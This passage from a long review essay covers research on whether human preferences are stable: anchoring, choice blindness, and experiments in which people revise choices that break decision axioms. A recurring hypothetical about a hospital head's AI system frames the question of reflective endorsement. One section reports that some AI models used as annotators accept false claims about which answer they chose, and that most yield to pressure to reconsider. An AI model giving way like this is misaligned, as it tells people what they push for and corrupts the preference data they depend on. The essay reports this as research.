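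Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, later published in a journal in 2021, combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices. The average correlation between the opening number and the price was about 0.27, and later studies tended to find weaker effects than earlier ones. It also depended on where the number came from:

| Opening number | Studies | Average correlation with the price |
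|---|---|---|
| Explicitly random | 23 | 0.21 |
| Fixed, with no explanation | 20 | 0.28 |
| Relevant to the product, such as what someone else paid | 10 | 0.42 |

A correlation of 0.21 means that the opening number accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in prices. In the original experiment with six products, the correlations ran from 0.32 to 0.52, or 10 to 27 percent of the variation. Studies that used real money found somewhat smaller effects, but the difference was no longer clear once Li and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies' design. Some small studies with weak results may be missing from the record, so the true average could be lower.

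Anchoring on questions of fact has replicated much better than anchoring on prices. The Many Labs teams repeated the classic experiments and found stronger effects than the originals had. We would expect this if people know more about what they would pay for a keyboard than about the membership of the United Nations.

### Numbers that look like advice

Li and colleagues found a modest effect for random numbers, while Ioannidis and colleagues found none. This may be partly because people don't always see a random number as random. In an experiment that Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson published in 1999, about a third of participants thought that a price made from their social security number was informative. Ioannidis and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments with real payments and found almost no effect in those that made the randomness plain, but a sizeable one in those that left room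 for doubt. They conclude that people mistake a meaningless number for a relevant one, much as employees may take a default pension fund for a recommendation. People's underlying preferences could then be stable.

This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Apart from the wine experiment, the studies with plainly random numbers all came from Fudenberg and colleagues, and they covered only consumer goods and simple lotteries. None of them asked people to price an unfamiliar experience such as the noise, where people have the least information to base a price on. It is also hard to see what someone could learn from a sum of money about a noise she has just heard, although she might take it as a hint about what other people ask to be paid. With the three noises, though, the first sum affected people's prices more than the last, which is puzzling if they treat the sums as hints.

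The wine experiment also gives some reason to think that people's prices were not fixed. After stating their first price, participants traded bottles with one another and then priced the wine again. The average distance between a person's price and the average first price in her trading group fell from 2.06 to 1.64 euros. Participants may have been learning what the wine cost in shops, or just following the others.

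The original claim that a meaningless number can triple what people will pay for ordinary products has not held up. Most people seem to have at least a rough price in mind for familiar goods, and a die roll hardly changes it. The argument about consistency still holds because it doesn't depend on the size of the effect. Anna and Ben would pass the same checks even if their prices differed by only 5 percent.

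The weak results for random numbers also offer limited reassurance, because the first figure a person meets outside a laboratory is rarely random. It is usually a list price, last year's budget or a suggested donation, and relevant-looking numbers like these had the strongest effect in the analysis by Li and colleagues. Starting figures can also bias surveys that ask people what better health is worth to them, a problem that Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, say has received little attention in that field. Any correction has to assume something about what people would have answered without a starting figure, but people who had no figure in mind may not have had such an answer.

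## People who defend a choice they did not make

An arbitrary number influences people before they answer, but researchers can also interfere afterwards. They let a person choose freely, then hand her the option she rejected as if she had picked it. Many people don't object, and when asked why they chose it, they give reasons. Psychologists call this choice blindness. The method tests whether someone's explanation of a choice is good evidence that she made it or stands behind it.

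### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. After the participant chose, he laid both photographs face down and slid the card hidden behind the chosen one across the table, covering the chosen photograph with his sleeve. The participant picked up the card, saw the face she had turned down about two seconds earlier, and explained why she had preferred it.

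Participants noticed 13 percent of the 354 swaps at the time. The figure rises to at most 26 percent when it includes participants who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to spot than swaps between similar ones.

Some explanations fit only the face in the participant's hand, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman was handed a

 picture of a dark-haired one and praised her dark hair. Others fit only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman praised her smile. Many fit either face. On average, people explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones, and at about the same length. They questioned their own motives in only 5 percent of cases. An invented justification that the speaker sincerely believes is called a confabulation.

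In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) repeated the trick in a supermarket with jam and tea. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

### Moral opinions on a clipboard

Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked about moral opinions instead. They had 160 people in a park rate their agreement with 12 moral statements, from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that large-scale government surveillance of email and internet traffic should be forbidden as a means of fighting crime and terrorism.

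The statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip. When a participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed a second set of statements underneath. Two of these had the opposite meaning, with "permitted" in place of "forbidden", but the participant's ratings had not moved. The experimenter then asked the participant to read some of the answers aloud and explain them, and checked each one by saying "so you do agree that" and repeating the statement.

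Participants corrected 47 percent of the reversals, including the few they mentioned only afterwards, and 69 percent of participants missed at least one. Three raters, who did not know the original answers, judged what participants had said in defence of their ratings. All three agreed that 53 percent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The average missed reversal moved a person's stated opinion by 4.4 points out of a possible 8, so the missed reversals were not limited to answers near the middle of the scale.

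Some participants may have missed a changed word, as people seem to have done with the form that said "Do NOT notify me". But a participant who missed it would have kept arguing for her original view.

### How long the change lasts

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had 40 people choose between pairs of faces, sometimes swapped the chosen face for the rejected one, and had them choose between the same pairs again later in the session. People repeated their original choice 93 percent of the time when there had been no swap and 57 percent of the time after a swap. When they had missed the swap, they repeated it 44 percent of the time, so they chose the face they had first rejected more often than not.

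The last figure probably overstates the effect of the trick, because people are more likely to miss a swap when they already had little preference. The drop from 93 to 57 percent doesn't have this problem, because it covers every swapped pair and the experimenters decided which pairs to swap.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, that looked for effects a week later. Participants used a tablet to mark their agreement with 12 Swedish policy proposals, such as moving control of schools from local councils to the state. They then went over four of their answers with the experimenter. The tablet had moved two of these to the other side of the scale, and participants could press a button to change any answer that looked wrong. They accepted about half of the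 altered answers. They rated the same proposals on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week.

| Original answer | On the opposite side minutes later | On the opposite side a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 11% and 13% | 12% and 17% |
| Switched, and the person corrected it | 10% and 6% | 10% and 8% |
| Switched, and the person accepted it | 73% and 67% | 41% and 47% |

(Each cell gives the first experiment, then the second.)

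People had been less confident about the switched answers they did not correct, so some of those might have changed even without the switch. A fairer comparison includes all the switched answers, corrected or not. Even a single false record produced a small shift in these. A week later, on a 100-point scale, they were about 5 points closer to the false answer than untouched answers were in the first experiment, and about 7 points closer in the second.

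Half the participants only read their answers aloud, and the other half also gave reasons. Across both experiments, the estimated shift after a week on the false answers people accepted was about 11 points for those who gave no reasons and 20 for those who did. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that people persuaded themselves by arguing. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because people who had to give reasons also corrected more of the false answers, so the ones they accepted may have been those they cared about least. Giving reasons made no clear difference across all the false answers, accepted or corrected.

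Other results on lasting change are mixed. Strandberg and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with faces, by Taya and others, in which the effect was gone after a week. A Swedish study found that switching people's answers on a political survey shifted their voting intentions shortly before an election. But *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no such shift in Argentina.

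### Annotators who explained the wrong answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to the kind of comparison used in RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and selected the better one in each pair. After ten of the comparisons, a new page normally showed the selected answer alone and asked the participant to justify the choice. On four of those ten, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 percent went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 people objected to none.

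AI models first sorted the justifications by which of the two answers they described, without being shown which swaps people had objected to. Wu then checked the results by hand.

| Category | What the justification contained | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | A statement that this was not the answer they had selected | 9% |
| Recall | Details found only in the answer they had really selected | 34.5% |
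| Accepted | Details found only in the answer on the page | 21% |
| Generic | Praise that would fit either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

One participant had selected an answer linking the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet. She praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". This is clear confabulation, but only 21 percent of the justifications were like it. More of them described the answer the person had really chosen, which suggests that many people remembered their choice and either didn't read the page closely or didn't bother to complain. The 91 percent who said nothing are therefore a poor measure of how many had lost track of their preference.

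Wu also tried the method on fifteen AI models that might replace human annotators, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Nine of them almost always objected when told that they had picked the answer they had rejected, while the other six accepted this 4 to 33 percent of the time. When Wu instead told the models that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the typical model gave in 91 percent of the time.

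### Wrong labels that hardly show

Wu then measured how much wrong labels would harm a reward model. Wu used 160,800 pairs of AI answers that Anthropic had published, each labeled with the answer an annotator preferred. Wu reversed the labels on a random 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the pairs and trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

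Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Wu also recorded the average margin, which is how much higher that score is:

margin = r_preferred − r_rejected

The margin halved when 16 percent of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one. Accuracy changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels reversed, 2.5 with 20 percent and 4.5 with 30 percent. It dropped to the level of guessing only at 50 percent, when the labels carry no information.

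The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. Suppose 80 percent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. A model that fits these judgments gives A a margin of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. If a fifth of the labels are then reversed at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent of the comparisons, and the margin falls to ln(0.68 / 0.32), or 0.75. The margin nearly halves, but accuracy stays the same because A still scores higher than B.

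A weaker margin matters when developers use the scores to pick answers. Wu had a separate AI model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, let each reward model choose the best, and scored the winners with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the selection improved the answers, and at 50 percent it did no better than picking at random. The scores from the models trained on reversed labels still rose as they had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have missed the problem. Reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the lowest margins, the close calls, nearly eliminated the signal, while reversing the 30 percent with the highest margins left most of it intact.

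These results show that accuracy is a poor way to detect bad labels. They don't show that real labels are bad, and neither does the experiment with annotators. The swap took place on the justification page, after each person had chosen, and the recorded choice did not change. Wu argues that it makes no difference whether people noticed the swap but said nothing, since platforms collect only the label and the signal is corrupted either way. But in this experiment, the label still matched the person's choice. To connect the annotator experiment to the reward model results, someone would have to show that annotators who miss a swap would also choose differently if asked again, and Wu lists repeat testing as future work. The reward models were also small, and wrong labels affected the larger of the two less.

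### Noticing and keeping quiet

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) is the most serious challenge to this whole line of research. In its first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and the computer swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants spent five seconds looking at the photograph they had supposedly chosen before explaining their choice, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise.

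Participants objected to 56 percent of the swaps. Before the researchers revealed the swaps, 30 of the 41 participants mentioned them when asked whether they had noticed anything special. Afterwards, participants identified 83 percent of the swaps they had let pass. Most of those who had stayed silent said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, the computer had made an error, or it was part of the experiment. Participants' pupils had widened at both reported and unreported swaps.

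The results were less clear in a second experiment, where 23 people judged grey photographs of faces like those in the original study. They later identified only 29 percent of the swaps they had not reported, and about a third of the pairs they named had not been swapped. Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed 65.5 percent of unreported swaps. That average depends heavily on the colour photographs. It may also be too high, because a person who knows that swaps took place can infer some of them from which picture she prefers.

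In face-to-face experiments, some participants may also stay silent out of politeness, since objecting comes close to accusing the experimenter of a trick. Hall and colleagues tried to make objecting easy by telling participants that they had no moral or political agenda. Participants could also blame a slip of the pen, as those who corrected their answers usually did. Participants often seemed astonished when told about the trick. Johansson also told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews had ruled out fear of speaking up, though people too polite to object during an experiment may be too polite to admit it afterwards.

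Neither politeness nor noticing the false answer and keeping quiet easily explains why people gave different answers on paper a week later. Someone who had only been humouring the experimenter should have gone back to her old opinion. Grassi and colleagues suggest that these people changed their minds when they saw the false answer, and later forgot the original one. If so, they understood their own choices better than the first studies implied, but their preferences still depended on which answer the screen showed as theirs.

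### Forgetting an answer without losing the preference

People can also miss a swap because they forget what they chose. Unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, and Wu's participants had read two short texts once and then saw only one of them. An annotator might forget which text she chose and still choose the same one every time she saw the pair. Many of the pairs were also hard to choose between. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, when chance would give 50.

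In experiments that repeated the questions, people who could not tell that they were holding a photo of the wrong face still picked the same face again 93 percent of the time when nobody switched the photos. Most of the political answers that the tablet had not altered also stayed on the same side for a week. A preference can therefore stay the same each time someone asks about it and still change once the person believes that she has said the opposite, so asking twice would not reveal this weakness.

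### What an explanation is worth

Suppose the hospital head approves one of two plans for surgery, and a fault in the AI system records the other. A week later the system asks her why she approved the plan on record, and she may give a fluent, specific answer about shorter waiting lists. The system could mistake this for strong evidence of reflective endorsement, since she appears to have both approved the plan and defended it. She might have defended the other plan equally well, and arguing for this one may lead her to prefer it.

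Some justifications after a swap plainly came from the original choice, so the experiments don't prove that people invent all their reasons. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that explanations of real choices are often confabulated too, but they couldn't check, because an invented reason and a true one both fit the option the person chose. The experiments do show that confidence, detail and feeling don't help distinguish invented reasons from true ones. An explanation is better evidence when it would have been hard to give for the alternative, for example when a person names a flaw in the plan she chose and says why she accepts it.

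Reflective endorsement also has a problem, because it requires people to look at their own earlier answers. Those answers influence what people conclude, so whoever keeps the record has some control over the conclusion.

### Firmly held views

People notice swaps more often when they care about the subject. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85 percent of the swaps. In another study they cite, people who had answered questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in exams, noticed nearly all of them. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, participants had been more confident about the answers they later corrected, and those answers had barely changed a week later.

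Strong opinions only partly protected people in the park from missing the reversals. When they had marked the very end of the scale, they still missed 31 percent of them, although these reversals turned complete agreement into complete disagreement. The statements concerned disputed questions such as surveillance, prostitution and the war in Gaza, on which a person can feel strongly and still see merit in the other side. The results are therefore weak evidence about convictions such as the belief that it is wrong to torture a child. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general missed as many reversals as everyone else, while their confidence in a particular answer better predicted whether they would notice its reversal.

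## What people do when shown their own inconsistencies

Some researchers show people their real answers, point out where these break a general rule of consistent choice, and ask what they want to do about it. This is the most direct test of reflective endorsement, because people respond with the facts and their earlier choices in front of them, whereas in choice blindness experiments they look back at answers they never gave. If people settle these conflicts the same way however the researcher raises them, an AI system could aim at the answers they settle on.

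### Savage corrects an answer

In May 1952, at a Paris conference on the theory of risk, the French economist Maurice Allais asked the American statistician Leonard Savage two questions during a lunch break. Savage's answers violated one of the axioms for rational choice that he was there to present. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) retells the episode and analyses how Savage dealt with it.

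In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage described the questions as lotteries with 100 numbered tickets and a single draw. He had to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
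| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. Gamble 1 is appealing because it makes a person rich for certain. People choose Gamble 4 because its prize is five times as large as Gamble 3's and the chance of winning is almost the same (10 percent instead of 11). Economists call this combination of preferences the Allais paradox.

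It breaks the sure-thing principle, which says that if two options give the same result in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. Gambles 1 and 2 both pay $500,000 on tickets 12 to 100, and Gambles 3 and 4 both pay nothing on them. If you cover the last column of the table, the two choices are identical. The same conflict appears in terms of expected utility. Once the shared tickets cancel out, a person who prefers Gamble 1 must have

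0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.01 × u($0)

while a person who prefers Gamble 4 must have the opposite inequality. Nobody who maximises expected utility can give both answers. Allais thought the answers reasonable all the same, and took them as a reason to doubt the theory.

Savage admitted he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his first answers. But he then looked only at tickets 1 to 11 and asked himself whether he would trade a gift of $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that by switching he had "corrected an error".

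Someone who likes risk could have corrected the other answer instead, by moving from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. The sure-thing principle requires only that one of the two answers change. Dietrich and colleagues accept that Savage corrected what he himself judged to be an error, but for this reason they deny that his example shows how an outsider could identify errors in other people's choices. The hospital head also has to decide which of her two answers to change. Savage decided by describing the choice in a third way and trusting his reaction to that.

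### Reading the case for the other side

Savage was defending his own theory, so his change of mind is weak evidence about other people. Mongin (2017) describes a short series of experiments in the 1970s, inspired by Allais, in which researchers asked ordinary participants to explain their choices and drew conclusions about rationality from the answers. In the best-known experiment of the period, Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave 29 people an Allais problem, showed them an argument against their answers, and let them choose again. The most common pattern was still to violate the sure-thing principle, but the group was small and the money was imaginary.

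In 2024, the economists Humphrey and Kruse published a larger version with real payments. They recruited 147 people through the University of Osnabrück and had them make 30 choices between lotteries, including one Allais pair. Each person then saw their two answers to that pair again, next to an argument. People who had broken the principle read Savage's case for it, and people who had followed it read Allais's case for breaking it. The instructions said that there were no right or wrong answers and that nobody had to follow the argument they read. Everyone then made the two choices again.

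| | Followed the principle afterwards | Broke it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Had followed it (87 people, read Allais's argument) | 54 | 33 |
| Had broken it (60 people, read Savage's argument) | 32 | 28 |

The share of people who broke the principle was about 41 percent both before and after the arguments, but 65 of the 147 people had changed sides. Savage's argument led 53 percent of its readers to follow the principle, and Allais's argument led 36 percent of its readers to adopt his pattern of answers.

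Some people would probably have changed their answers without reading the arguments, and the experiment had no group that simply chose again. But random changes don't explain the direction of the switches. A person can break the principle by choosing the safe gamble in the first pair and the risky one in the second, which is Allais's pattern, or by doing the reverse. Before people read the arguments, one kind of violation was roughly as common as the other. Of the 33 people who started breaking the principle after reading Allais's argument, 31 followed his pattern. By the end, 50 of the 61 violations followed it.

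People could also have moved towards whatever they had just read out of politeness to the experimenter. Humphrey and Kruse reply that politeness would have moved both groups equally, but people who read Savage's argument switched more often. This reply shows only that politeness was not the whole explanation. Better evidence comes from Kruse's doctoral research, where people who read both arguments were about as likely to switch as people who read only the opposing one.

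Humphrey and Kruse conclude that it can be reasonable to break the principle. Their result also makes considered approval difficult to act on in practice. If the hospital head's AI system showed her the best argument against her current view before recording her answer, it could change her mind fairly often, whichever view she started with.

### Choosing the rules before the lotteries

People feel some pressure to agree with an economist's argument. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by letting people choose whether to commit to rules, so that any later conflict would be between two of their own decisions. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

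The first stage presented 18 rules as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, participants said whether they wanted it to choose for them or would rather choose for themselves. With transitivity, for example, someone who had picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A when the choice was between A and C. Six of the rules were standard axioms and six were meaningless fillers. The other six were controls, included to catch people who would accept any rule. They reversed the axioms, for example by giving that person C.

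In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to provoke violations. In the third, they saw each rule they had asked for beside the choices that broke it. They could drop the rule, change the choices, do both, or do neither. Any decision from any stage could determine their pay.

Participants asked for the standard axioms about 85 percent of the time and for the control rules about 10 percent of the time. But people who had asked for an axiom still broke it in 30 percent of the relevant choices, compared with 24 percent for people who had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

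The conflicts ended as follows:

| Axiom | What it requires | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | Pick the lottery with the better chance of every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
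| Independence | If A beats B, A mixed with C beats B mixed with C | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | Swapping a part that both options share for another shared part makes no difference | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | Make the same choice when the same question returns | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

(In the remaining cases, people did both or made a change that left a conflict.)

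Nielsen and Rehbeck emphasise the 277 conflicts that people resolved by changing their choices or dropping the axiom. In 218 of these, or 79 percent, people kept the axiom and changed their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the original choices as mistakes by the participants' own standards. But those 218 are only 47 percent of all 468 conflicts. People dropped the axiom in 59 conflicts, or 13 percent, and did neither in the other 191. Dominance and independence account for well over half of all the conflicts, and for both, the most common response was to change nothing.

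Some people may have left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. Participants left 31 percent unresolved the first time they met a conflict for a given axiom and 40 percent the last time, though that rise could be chance. In another version, where people had to pay $1 to make their own choice, the share rose clearly, from 33 to 65 percent. Others may not have understood why their choices broke the rule. A person can also want a rule in general but make an exception to it, as Gilboa and two other decision theorists have argued, and then has nothing to correct.

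Even when people change their choices to follow the rule, there is more than one possible explanation. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule "were the ones that troubled me most to choose", and that they had switched them all to what the rule would pick. The participant may have had a preference all along, which the rule helped them recover. Or they may have had no preference between two difficult lotteries and used the rule to form one, which is closer to the view that preferences are constructed.

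### Rules that are harder to follow

Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated a shorter version online with 500 people, using only the independence axiom and, as a control, its opposite. Three-quarters asked for the axiom and one-quarter for its opposite. When people's choices then broke a rule they had asked for, they changed those choices to fit it in 31 percent of conflicts, whichever of the two rules it was. So in this experiment, people's willingness to change their choices to fit independence was not evidence that they found it more compelling than its opposite.

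When people's lottery choices conflicted with the independence axiom, those who did worse on a test of careful thinking were more likely to keep the axiom and change their choices. People with below-average scores changed their choices in 36 percent of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17 percent. People with above-average scores changed their choices in 27 percent and dropped the axiom in 30 percent. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the axiom appealed more to people who understood it better, although the test is an imperfect measure of that understanding.

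Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one axiom at a time. The first analysis had treated conflicts from the same person as independent, and they corrected for this. People clearly preferred all six axioms to their opposites. But they were reliably more willing to change their choices to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite for only two of the six, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

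For some of the other four axioms, there was too little data to show a difference. Few people asked for the control version of consistency, so it produced only seven conflicts for comparison, and the control version of branch independence produced eight. People changed their choices in 79 percent of conflicts with consistency, as often as for any other axiom, so it would be odd to conclude that they did not see those choices as mistakes. The negative result is much better supported for independence, because the online experiment had 216 conflicts with its opposite.

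Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. It confirmed the direction of the original findings, but the effects were weaker:

| Irrelevant alternatives | Ohio students | New online sample |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the axiom | 83% | 78% |
| Asked for its opposite | 12% | 51% |
| Average share of violations corrected, axiom | 71% | 21% |
| Average share of violations corrected, opposite | 17% | 7% |

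Since 78 percent and 51 percent add up to 129 percent, at least 29 percent of the new participants must have asked for both the rule and its opposite. These people had either misunderstood the diagrams or stopped paying attention, so their yes to the axiom is poor evidence that they approved of it.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that results differed between axioms because people correct violations only of rules simple enough to grasp. In Ohio, the tests of dominance, independence and branch independence all involved mixtures of lotteries, and people often left those conflicts unresolved. But the lotteries also differed between tests. In two of the three tests of transitivity, one option was so much better than the others that a violation was probably a slip, which is easy to spot afterwards. When lotteries are closer in value, a person can break a rule for a reason she still accepts on reflection.

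### Rules people chose to break

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, thought that the Ohio experiment had made the axioms look too good. Any sensible rule looks attractive beside its absurd opposite, and nothing in the materials gave people a reason to reject one. They therefore removed the control rules and fillers, and called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a rule. They also picked lotteries that gave people a reason to break the axioms. One pair tested dominance:

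| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20 percent chance of €30, but A offers a 42 percent chance of €9 and B only 38 percent, so A is better. However, if the last column comes up, someone who took A gets nothing and knows that B would have paid €30. Someone who wants to avoid that regret might take B. In an older experiment with the same design and smaller prizes, 42 percent of people chose B.

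In the main experiment, 237 people at the University of Bonn first judged four axioms, and 83 percent asked for dominance, 68 percent for transitivity, 54 percent for consistency and 40 percent for branch independence. They then chose between lotteries. In the last stage, they reviewed all their choices for one axiom together, including those that complied with it.

The 237 people and four axioms gave 948 cases. In 561 of them, both the person's original and final choices followed the axiom. Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ended up both asking for the axiom and obeying it, and intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. There were 73 mistakes, 167 intentional violations and 147 cases that fitted neither definition. About 70 percent of the cases that fitted a definition were therefore intentional, rising to 91 percent for branch independence.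 Dominance was the exception, with mistakes and intentional violations about equally common.

The gap between this result and the Ohio one is much smaller than the headline figures suggest, because the two studies counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had asked for an axiom and then broken it. Herweg and colleagues also counted people who had never wanted it. The percentages they report imply that only 49 of the 167 intentional violations came from people who had first asked for the axiom and later dropped it, while 71 of the 73 mistakes came from people who had asked for it from the start. So among people with a conflict to resolve, 71 changed their choices and 49 dropped the axiom. This means 59 percent favoured the axiom, compared with 79 percent in Ohio.

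There is a good case for including people who never wanted the axiom, since someone who rejects a rule, breaks it and stands by both decisions has answered clearly and consistently. But such a person may have clicked through the last stage without thinking. About 90 percent of all decisions about axioms stayed the same from beginning to end.

The layout of the lotteries strongly affected how often people broke dominance. In the main experiment, 52 percent broke it at least once. Another 112 people saw the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and chances, without the columns that encourage regret, and none of them broke it. In this group, too, most clear violations of the other three axioms were intentional (71 to 87 percent). The layout therefore affected people's choices, but it had little effect on whether they stood by the ones that broke a rule.

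Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) had already described this experiment in an earlier paper with the same title, so the two papers are not separate evidence. The earlier paper examines whether people who break the axioms would prefer to delegate their choices to someone who follows them. "Delegation" describes what participants decided more accurately than "endorsement", because they were choosing whether to hand over a decision. A person may think that transitivity is correct, trust herself to follow it, and prefer to choose for herself. So more people than the 40 percent who asked for branch independence may have approved of it. The hospital head might likewise agree with every principle her AI system uses and still refuse to let it choose the plan.

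### Retirement choices seen side by side

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, did not ask people to judge rules in the abstract. They gave 596 students at Cornell University imaginary choices between safer and riskier retirement investments, and presented the same investments in several ways. One version showed an investment in stages, with a chance event at each stage, and another showed only the overall chance of each final income. When a student's answers differed, she saw both on one screen and said whether it made sense to choose the same thing in both questions or to choose differently. She could then change one answer, both or neither. (Harbaugh and colleagues had left people to spot such conflicts themselves.)

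Two to four weeks later, 237 of these students repeated the procedure. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies between equivalent versions fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of those possible, and circular preferences fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent.

The question might have nudged students towards consistency, since an experimenter who puts two answers side by side seems to expect something. To check for this, about half of the invitations to revise concerned pairs of answers that already agreed. Students changed those only 1.9 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for pairs that conflicted, so they weren't just changing answers whenever someone asked. They may still have wanted to look consistent, because students whose answers already agreed could do so by leaving them alone.

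Benjamin and colleagues had split independence into six simpler rules, and the students moved towards five of them. The exception was the irrelevance of background counterfactuals, which says, roughly, that a choice should not depend on what would have happened if earlier events had turned out differently. Students broke this rule as often at the end of the second session as they had at the start.

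Allais's answers make sense for someone who would hate to end up with nothing after turning down a guaranteed $500,000. The lotteries in Bonn gave people a chance to avoid regret, and many people stood by choices that broke a rule. People seem more willing to correct circular preferences or a misread probability than to stop caring about regret. No experiment has tested this pattern directly, but it suggests that some violations reflect concerns people still hold after thinking them over.

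Benjamin and colleagues also estimated how the revisions affected the students' attitudes to risk, assuming their underlying preferences obeyed expected utility theory. The random variation in their answers fell by 70 percent, while their average caution did not clearly change. The noise reading predicts this, although the estimates of caution were imprecise. The same results could also occur if students made up their minds during the experiment and about as many became bolder as became more cautious. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing whether students who saw the versions in different orders ended up with the same answers.

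### Whether approval of a rule depends on how someone asks

If people's verdicts change with the wording, a natural remedy is to ask for their principles and let those settle the conflicts. This works only if people's approval of the principles is steadier than their verdicts. The students in Ohio and Bonn approved of supposedly similar axioms at very different rates:

| Axiom | Asked for it in Ohio | Asked for it in Bonn |
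|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 90% | 83% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 68% |
| Consistency | 85% | 54% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 40% |

Both groups judged the axioms before seeing any lotteries, so differences between the lotteries can't explain this gap. The gap is also too large to be mostly chance. The 112 people in Bonn who later saw the plain lists judged the axioms under the same conditions as the main group, and their answers were within about 6 points of the main group's on every axiom.

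It is too early to conclude that the way of asking made the difference. Herweg and colleagues also changed the name, the diagrams, the explanations and the surrounding rules, and their participants were different students in a different country. They changed the consistency rule itself, which in Ohio meant giving the same answer to the same question, but in Bonn meant treating two lotteries alike if they offered the same chances of the same prizes, even when the prizes came up on different numbers. A person who worries about regret can accept the Ohio version and reject the Bonn version without contradicting herself, so the 31-point gap for consistency is weak evidence about the effect of elicitation.

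The results for branch independence are more puzzling. Under the Bonn version, if two lotteries offer the same chance of the same sum of money, replacing that sum with another in both should not change which lottery a person prefers. This looks like a special case of the Ohio version, in which the shared part can be any lottery. Anyone who accepted the broader rule should have accepted the narrower one, yet the narrower one got half as much support. Either the presentation mattered a great deal, or many people in one of the groups did not understand what they were agreeing to.

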